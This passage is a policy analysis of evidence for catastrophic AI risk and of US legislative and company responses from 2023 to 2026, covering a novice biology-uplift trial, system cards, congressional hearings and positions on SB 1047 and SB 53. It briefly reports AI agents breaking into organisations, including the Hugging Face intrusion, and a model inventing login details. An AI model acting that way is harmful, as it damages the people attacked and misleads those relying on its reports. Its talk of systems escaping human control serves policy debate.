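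The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and using chatbots, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core task had three parts, which together imitate how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Volunteers had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA correctly, and produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

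Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three parts, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just put under stricter safeguards, and, from August, OpenAI's GPT-5. The volunteers therefore had much the same technology that the 2025 ratings covered, but without its main protections, the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

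The trial's result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from model access, but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work proved far harder. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, that range is consistent with about 16 to 170 succeeding with a model.

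There were also signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the low success rates. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

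The models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a person learning to judge by eye whether cells are healthy needs to see somebody do it.

Computer-based tests give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* reports that novices with models answered more than 17% of biology questions and problems correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The gain is still large and clearly significant. A system card that reports only this kind of test may be accurate and still lead a committee to greatly overestimate what a novice could make.

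The trial is also relevant to Amodei's forecast to the Senate in July 2023 that models might supply all the missing steps within two to three years. The volunteers worked at the start of that period, and the results suggest that models were not yet supplying those steps. The trial did not test the rest of the period. It also did not test a determined group with some training, since most volunteers were beginners working alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

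The question was unsettled even in RAND's own publications. A year after Mouton's team reported no significant difference, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey 2025), which argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models had improved in between, but the two studies also used different kinds of evidence. Brent and McKelvey relied on examples of the guidance that models give, but the Boston volunteers had trouble turning good guidance into results.

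### Cyberattacks, where the test is closer to the deed

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model that breaks into a realistic test network has done most of what an attacker would need to do. Ratings of this ability are therefore less affected by the difference between answering questions about a task and carrying it out. By late 2025 there was also a real-world example.

That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. By its account, the AI did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also said the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. On 17 December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities,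 appeared before the House Committee on Homeland Security at a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services.

This was stronger evidence than a rating because somebody had carried out the attacks, but it was still a company's account of its own product. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check it. The campaign also did not disprove the trade groups' claim that SB 1047's harms were "entirely theoretical", because the groups meant mass casualties and nobody had died. But it made AI-run hacking a present harm, which a homeland security committee could examine without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

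The next evidence came partly from outside the companies. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own network-attack test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and judged the result itself. In September OpenAI gave a model its first "Critical" rating for cyber abilities, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, so legislators could cite a real intrusion alongside the rating. No comparable event is known to support the biology ratings.

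### What a legislator can learn from a system card

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test the model passed | The model could do this task under these conditions | Whether an attacker could use it to do harm, and how many would try |
| A test the model failed | These testers did not get the model to do it | Whether better testers, or more time, would have |
| A precautionary rating | The company could not rule the danger out | How likely the danger is |
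| A government institute's test | The same as the company's test, with a judge who does not sell the model | How the model would fare against a defended target |
| A report of misuse | Somebody used the model this way | How often it happens, and what the attacker could have done without the model |

A system card is most useful against the claim that a model cannot do something. One sound test result showing that it can is enough to refute the claim, and the company had reasons not to report it. System cards are least useful for estimating probability, which the break-even calculation for SB 1047 required. The yearly chance of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get materials, and whether the police find them first. No developer tests any of these factors. RAND's count of 36 biological attacks in half a century is more relevant to them than any system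 card, although it comes from a period when almost nobody had access to a capable model.

Ratings from different years are also hard to compare, because an apparent rise can partly reflect changes in a company's rules. OpenAI revised its scale in April 2025 and dropped the "medium" level it had given o1, so the "High" rating for ChatGPT agent is not simply one step above o1's.

Independent testing would help, but Walsh pointed out in 2024 that the conflict of interest remains when companies pay for studies of their own models, while an independent group may not get access to an unreleased or modified version like the one OpenAI gave its biologists. Hong's team depended partly on industry funding, including money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design. The Hawley–Blumenthal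 AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. Companies would then no longer choose the tests, if the government could hire people able to design better ones.

Advocates do not always use the test results available to them. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, written for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, Knapp (2026) told Congress in August that every lost day threatened "humanity itself", but he cited no test results. His better argument, that developers have no clear legal duties and federal agencies no clear instructions, does not depend on what the tests showed.

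Test results also do not determine what a law should require. The same month, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a new RAND report that called AI-enabled biological weapons potentially catastrophic but manageable. The report set out nine ways to reduce the danger, addressed to government, scientists and the public health system as well as technology companies. Someone who accepted every biology rating of 2025 could still prefer Lofgren and Eshoo's proposal to control the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs. Hong's trial gives that proposal some support, since the laboratory work stopped most of the volunteers.

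A committee that receives a system card can ask the developer how test participants performed without the model, how many there were, what training they had, and whether the safeguards were switched off, none of which a rating shows. It can also ask what result would have led the company to a lower rating. If the company cannot name one, the rating was a policy decision, and legislators should weigh it as they would any other company policy.

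## Congressional hearings of 2024 and 2025: insiders' warnings and the race with China

On 17 September 2024, a few days after OpenAI published the o1 system card, the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in 2023 heard from people who had worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. Blumenthal still chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was still its senior Republican. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to hold hearing on artificial intelligence regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

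### "Science fiction or marketing"

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on the gap between how AI is discussed inside leading AI companies and in public. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, she said outsiders often treat talk of human-level AI "as either science fiction or marketing", while the companies pursue it as a serious goal. Many people at the companies expected to reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be one to three years away. Many of the same people believed that success could, at the extreme, "lead to literal human extinction".

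This was better evidence against the charge that the warnings were marketing than against the charge that they were science fiction. If employees believe the warning, the companies did not simply invent it to impress customers, but the employees could still be wrong. Toner said she did not know how long the country had to prepare, or how hard such systems would be to control.

Toner also answered the companies' argument that the science was too young for regulation. She said they were in effect admitting that they had no good way to tell whether their systems would cause massive harm, while market pressure drove their decisions. This is a good reply to a company that wants to release a model despite the immature science but cites that immaturity to avoid rules. It is less effective against Lofgren, who was not selling a model and doubted that a law could require tests nobody knew how to run.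 But most of Toner's six proposals would help with that problem too. They included research on measuring AI, outside audits, disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on its technical staff. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he told senators that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, and that it could plausibly exist in as little as three years. He said it could carry out cyberattacks on its own or help people create new biological weapons. He also said that for long periods, security holes at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal GPT-4, and that the team assigned to keep smarter systems under control no longer existed. These last two claims concerned things he had seen at work, and the Senate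 could have checked them with a subpoena.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the odds that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by about September 2027, three years away, at 10% or more. Amodei had given the subcommittee no probability in 2023. Spread evenly, Saunders's 10% is about 3.5% a year, well above the break-even rates for a $50 billion disaster in the calculation for SB 1047. However, he was estimating the chance that a dangerous system would exist, and the calculation requires the chance that a disaster would follow. The only support he gave for his estimate was that many colleagues talked in similar terms.

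### How the senators responded

No senator who questioned the witnesses called the danger imaginary. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that the idea of human-level AI was "very far from science fiction". Hawley said the executives who had made rosy predictions to the subcommittee always seemed to have money at stake, and he thanked the witnesses for having less of a financial stake. He read Toner a passage of Altman's 2023 testimony about OpenAI's extensive safety testing and asked whether it was accurate. She said the company could accurately be described that way, and that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Earlier she had told Blumenthal that Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

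Most of the other questions were about more immediate issues, as in 2023. Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and fake election videos, Padilla about the government's new testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Durbin about whether federal staff could understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Kennedy, who in 2023 had asked what to do about AI that might kill everyone, now asked what a licence would achieve and why existing tort and contract law was not enough. Blackburn began with privacy, then asked how a system that acts differs from one that only thinks, and whether the difference mattered for AGI.

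The two witnesses who worked on present harms did not dispute the warnings directly. David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, told Blumenthal that the date of AGI "might not be that important". At conferences of researchers trying to prevent human extinction, he had found that they wanted almost the same laws as he did on liability, licensing, registration and the labelling of synthetic media. Margaret Mitchell, from the "Stochastic Parrots" group, said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in an AI system. She preferred systems built for specific tasks because developers can test them more rigorously.

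Blumenthal told Harris that he was "absolutely right", saying that the abuses were already visible and Congress needed to act now. The discussion therefore moved past Saunders's estimate without anyone asking how he had reached it. Harris had at least given a reason for moving on, whereas Blumenthal gave none when he shifted from extinction to jobs in 2023. But how strict the shared remedies should be still depends partly on whether Saunders's 10% figure is reasonable.

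Hawley said that many witnesses over the previous year and a half had raised the race with China, usually to suggest that Congress should do little or nothing. Toner called this argument "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said that China regulates its own AI companies quite heavily and that they were struggling with a weak economy and American limits on chip exports. She added that regulation can help companies by increasing consumers' trust in their products. Saunders thought that a large AI disaster would harm innovation far more than regulation would, and compared it to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power.

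Blumenthal said he hoped the text of his and Hawley's bill, then only a framework, would be ready "very, very shortly". It took a year, during which Republicans won control of the Senate and another committee took the lead on AI.

### May 2025: Europe as the warning

On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. All four witnesses ran or helped run companies that sell AI or the equipment for it: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave.

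Cruz said the country had to choose between its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he argued that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, that the American economy was now more than 50% larger, and that technology and shale gas and oil explained nearly all the difference. He blamed European regulation for the gap in technology. He complained that Biden's executive order had cast AI as "dangerous and opaque", and compared government guidance documents on best practice to something out of Orwell. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* reported that he also called standards a "code word for regulation" at the hearing.

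The comparison with Europe gives Cruz's argument only limited support. He attributed part of the gap to shale, which is unrelated to software rules. The AI Act became law only in 2024, so it cannot explain three decades of slower growth. His figure that European companies receive only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups is more relevant, but investors also care about market size and the supply of capital. The comparison may be a fair warning about broad and expensive rules for ordinary technology companies, but it does not help decide whether the few developers of frontier models should test them for help with pathogens.

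None of the opening statements by Cruz, Altman or the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, mentioned biological weapons or loss of control. Cantwell said she was "all for winning" but thought standards would help American companies move faster. She complained that seven AI bills from the previous year had died. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said he slept better with the witnesses in charge. Altman, who had proposed licences in 2023, said a requirement to vet systems before release would be "disastrous". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

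After the hearing, Cruz used the word "catastrophic" to describe the consequences of losing the AI race to China, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up the same themes on 21 May. Its chairman, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, warned that heavy-handed rules could stop the next great American company and hand leadership to China, "which is close on our heels" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified beside witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and the AI Now Institute. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), he called the "European-ification" of American technology policy a serious threat and counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills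 introduced in under five months.

The week before, Republicans had voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, called the ban a "big handout to Big Tech" and defended state laws because they protect privacy and help stop scams. She answered the argument about the race with China by pointing to present harms. Neither her short statement nor Bilirakis's remarks mentioned catastrophe, though the ban would have covered state laws against catastrophic harms as well as present ones. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that contained it at the start of July.

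### The China committee hears about two races

The most serious discussion of catastrophic risk in a 2025 hearing took place on 25 June, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party met to discuss, in the words of the hearing's title, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, spoke of a new Cold War with AI at its centre.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, played his colleagues a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, official transcript, 2025). He called this "nightmare scenario" a wake-up call for Congress. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should go on sale "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the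 laws that apply to people. A film clip was an odd choice for answering the charge that such risks are science fiction, and nobody yet knows how to establish that an AGI has human values. But Krishnamoorthi went further than most members, because he saw the Chinese threat as a reason to want safety from both countries.

Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, made the strongest opposing case. He said America could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down so much that China overtakes it, or if it carelessly lets China take its inventions and data.

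Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the committee that there were two races. In one, the United States competes with China for economic and military advantage. In the other, which he called "humanity against time", companies are approaching AI far more capable than people as scientists warn that its makers may lose control of it. He said that in the wrong hands and without guardrails, such systems could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty bank accounts. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weapons and loss of control. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The third witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

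Beall also took a firm line on China, asking for tighter protection of American technology and for deregulation so that AI would reach soldiers faster. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in a year. A member could therefore accept almost everything the committee's Republicans had said about competition and still vote for mandatory testing.

### A national danger without a national law

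On 18 September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", a title that made the majority's view clear. Two witnesses asked Congress to keep states from regulating frontier models, but they described the danger very differently.

Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, combined the older objection that AI risks are speculative with the newer one that regulation would hurt the United States in its race with China. He wrote that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as guilty of "some theoretical future crime" until they prove their innocence, and that a patchwork of state rules during an "AI Cold War" would be like the country shooting itself in the foot. He did not discuss how a frontier model might harm people.

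He took the risk more seriously in his recommendations than that phrase suggests. He wanted a federal standards agency and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more money and authority. He accepted that Congress might add light rules on transparency or liability. He wanted to exclude the states partly because their officials lack classified intelligence relevant to AI safety, a reason that would matter little if the crime were only theoretical. He was stricter on discrimination, where he would have barred states from requiring audits or impact assessments in advance but let them punish harmful uses under general laws.

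Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wrote in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that AI "has lowered the barriers" to making and using biological weapons, and that defences had not kept pace. He based his whole case on this danger, arguing that it put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under the national government, as with wars and epidemics. He told members in closing that the question was how, not whether, to protect Americans from "genuine risks".

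His evidence for the lowered barriers was thin. His footnote cites a report by a national commission on biotechnology, but the sentence he quotes is about China's growing strength in the field. The Boston laboratory trial, whose results came out the next year, found no clear advantage for novices who had access to models. But his constitutional argument does not depend on the stronger claim, because a national government prepares for many attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

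Frazier's practical argument was that no company can afford fifty training runs, so the strictest state would decide what model everyone gets. The Supreme Court had allowed California to ban the sale of pork from animals kept in certain conditions, but he wrote that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to satisfy one state differs from a model trained to satisfy another. This is a good objection to a state law that dictates how a model must behave, but it has much less force against SB 53, because a company can publish plans and report incidents without retraining its models.

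The greater problem with Frazier's position is that Congress had passed no law on frontier models. He argued that states may not regulate a national matter just because Congress has not, so until Congress acted, his rule would have left a danger he considered grave without specific regulation. He urged Congress to act, which separates him from people who dismiss the risk. But a member who wanted no law at all could cite his argument against state laws and ignore his call for a federal one.

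States continued to enact AI laws after the hearing. Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, whom Thierer had quoted as saying that differing state rules were no model for inspiring innovation, signed the RAISE Act in December. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's draft used the same division that both witnesses had proposed, with Congress governing how companies develop models and states policing how people use them.

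### Whether the China argument answers the warning

Cruz's committee and Blumenthal's subcommittee had different chairs, and chairs choose the witnesses, so these hearings do not show the same people changing their minds. The China argument was already being made before 2025, but after Republicans took control it became the main reason committee leaders gave for not regulating, and they seldom needed to say that the harm was hypothetical. In a review of that year's hearings, the R Street Institute concluded from one of them that winning the "AI Cold War" had become a top congressional concern.

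As Cruz used it, the argument about the race with China doesn't address whether the warnings are right. A legislator can answer a one-in-ten estimate of danger by saying that China is close behind without showing that the estimate is wrong. If a model can help someone release a pathogen, the country's lead over China doesn't protect the people who catch it.

A better version of the argument about the race with China answers the insiders' warning while accepting that very capable AI is dangerous. American law mainly binds American companies. If safety rules slow them enough for Chinese companies to take the lead, the most powerful models would belong to a government that Americans cannot vote out and whose precautions they cannot inspect. The United States would also have less influence over any international rules. Domestic safety rules could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

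A safety rule could raise the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by helping China take the lead, but whether it would depends on quantities that nobody at these hearings estimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 1% if American companies lead and 3% if Chinese companies do, and that China has a 20% chance of leading. The overall risk is then 1.4%. If a safety rule cuts the American figure to 0.8%, it still lowers the overall risk unless it raises China's chance of leading above about 27%. If Chinese leadership also carried a 1% risk, the rule could not raise the overall risk.

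On this reasoning, the China argument is a strong objection to a long pause that only one country observes or a licence that takes a year to obtain, but a weak one to a few weeks of testing or a duty to publish a safety plan, which would be unlikely to shift the odds by seven points. The argument also depends on what the race is for. Smith told the Commerce Committee that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. In that case, testing might help a country win by attracting foreign customers.

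Some safety rules would directly help the United States compete. Saunders had said that OpenAI's staff could have stolen its best model, and the second way to lose that Mahnken described was letting China take what Americans invent. SB 1047's requirement that developers secure models against theft would have helped with both problems. The argument about competing with China is also weakest on loss of control, since a system that escapes its makers' control threatens both countries, whichever one built it.

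### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from the previous administration's emphasis on safety. Hawley, who had preferred lawsuits in 2023 because agencies fall under the influence of industry, now proposed a testing programme inside the Department of Energy. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, quotes him as saying that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

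The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. It could not release the system until it complied, and it would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would have 90 days to set up classified tests in which expert teams try to defeat the system's safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would.

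Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria. The bill itself only requires developers to take part in testing and supply information before release. It sets no pass mark, so a developer could lawfully release a model that did terribly in the tests. The tests would produce a formal report for the developer and data for Congress, and the stated purpose is to base later regulation on "empirical testing". This is close to what Lofgren and Newsom had asked for in 2024, and the government would judge the results instead of the companies.

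The bill's weak point is its definitions. The programme would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which includes weapons, threats to infrastructure and loss of control, but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or "healthy labor markets". This breadth could attract members worried about jobs as well as those worried about pathogens, but laboratory tests are of little use for predicting effects on the labour market. "Loss of control" includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, so a chatbot built to sell shoes would qualify if it gave tax advice.

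Besides testing, the bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing, within 360 days. The programme would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing AI that exceeds human abilities and could escape human control. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action.

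## Companies that warned of catastrophe and opposed binding rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Altman asked a Senate panel for licensing of AI. In May 2025, he told another, chaired by Ted Cruz, that vetting AI systems before release would be "disastrous". He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Amodei later put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Yet most of the large developers objected to SB 1047, California's attempt to address such fears in law. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) reported that companies that had called for stronger guardrails "largely balked" at the bill. Critics concluded that the warnings were advertising, or a way to shut out smaller rivals.

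### Five companies and six measures

In the table, "unknown" means that a company's own letters and statements do not make its position clear, even if a trade association it belongs to took one. The entries on the EU Code of Practice for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft come from the European Commission's list of signatories.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
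| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed unless amended | Objected | Wrote to lawmakers; position unknown |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Unknown | Opposed the ban | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SB 53, 2025 | Warned of a patchwork of state rules; later supported the law | Endorsed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
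| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported by June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Federal proposals, 2026 | Wants mandatory rules, but has named no bill | Wants tighter rules; position on each bill unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Signing the EU Code is weaker evidence of support for regulation than it appears, because a developer that refuses must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. Most of the detailed public record comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it is less clear what other companies wanted. Google did tell California lawmakers that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

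Companies can also oppose a bill through their trade associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against SB 1047 or members of associations that were. One association it named, Chamber of Progress, had told a Senate committee that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction". The article notes that a member does not necessarily agree with everything its association does. But membership lets a company benefit from an argument that its chief executive could hardly make after signing a statement on extinction.

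None of the three companies with a detailed record called the danger imaginary in its own letters on SB 1047. That charge came mainly from the associations, investors and some researchers.

### OpenAI

On 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the bill's focus on developing and releasing frontier systems safely, but argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and should be managed by federal agencies with the relevant expertise. He also argued that states competing for the same few experts would weaken the federal effort. He thought states could usefully legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring. He quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California, but not her description of the risks as hypothetical.

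Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to state enforcement of the safety plans and to a new state board, he objected only over who would run them and proposed no change to what developers had to do.

His case for federal law would have been more convincing if he had pointed to a federal bill that did something similar. The three bills he named would have given the US AI Safety Institute backing from Congress, widened access to research resources, and paid for AI education. By his own descriptions, none of them required a developer to test a model. A stricter bill was not about to pass either, since Fortune (2024) had reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the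 elections.

Former OpenAI employees answered in a public letter. Like Wiener, they pointed out that developers had already promised most of what the bill required, and they said the bill would let the public hold the companies to those promises. They said OpenAI had also predicted that developers would leave because of the EU's AI Act, and that this had not happened. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

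In September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. This counts against the theory that the warnings were only marketing, because employees don't usually promote a product by supporting a law their employer opposes, but it doesn't show what the executives believed.

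After Trump returned to office, OpenAI talked less about danger. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a shift among the top AI companies from "begging for regulation" to confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. Altman's "disastrous" remark came two months later. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The company compared such a patchwork to regulating California's aerospace industry state by state during the Space Race. It asked him to harmonise state rules with national standards, though Congress had not passed any for frontier models.

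By June 2026 the company's position had changed. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. It wanted Congress to require a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wanted a comprehensive federal framework, once one existed, to override state laws on the same risks.

On 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, went further. In *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), he wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked Congress to adopt mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems, and to include common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. Until Congress acted, he wanted states to adopt similar laws that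 Congress could later turn into a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, described the request as including evaluation "gates" before a model's release, which would come close to what Altman rejected in 2025. Lehane's post is less definite. He mentions a gate among OpenAI's internal safeguards and wants governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, but he does not say whether an official could block a release.

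Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of synthetic gene orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the legislature had already passed all four bills when Lehane endorsed them, and Newsom signed two the same day.

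Lehane said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed the company's position. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could explain the post.

### Anthropic

Anthropic explained its objections to SB 1047 in much more detail. On 23 July 2024, its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the company would support the bill only if legislators amended it. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) accepted that future systems would very likely be able to cause catastrophes and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them.

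Dempsey objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's plan was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. He thought a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily enforce the wrong precautions.

Under his alternative, the largest developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could decide what it contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had committed the attack. Dempsey agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't prevent it, but he argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse.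 His argument counters the comparisons to hammers and motors made by people who wanted to regulate only uses.

Dempsey also called catastrophes "still hypothetical", much as the bill's opponents did. He meant that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should not prescribe them. He thought his approach would appeal to "honest skeptics", who could choose "at their own peril" not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. But a catastrophe would harm other people too, and after an engineered pandemic, liability would work no better than the lawsuits Hawley had proposed in 2023.

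Some of Anthropic's smaller requests would have reduced what outsiders could learn. It wanted narrower whistleblower protections and lower expectations of "independently reproducible testing procedures". Dempsey defended the testing request by saying that a developer can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts months. That is fair for a plan written before training, but legislators need reproducible tests to check a company's rating of its own model.

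Wiener accepted many of the amendments. He dropped the proposed state regulator and the criminal penalty for lying to the government (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). On 21 August, the day of Kwon's letter, Amodei told Newsom in a second letter that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Amodei remained concerned that a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

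Kwon and Amodei disagreed most clearly about Congress. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle national security risks. But he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law contains much of what Dempsey had requested for the company, including letting developers write their own safety plans and giving them 15 days to report most incidents, which he had proposed in place of 72 hours. It leaves out shared liability, which he had called the core of his proposal and which was meant to make this flexibility for developers safe.

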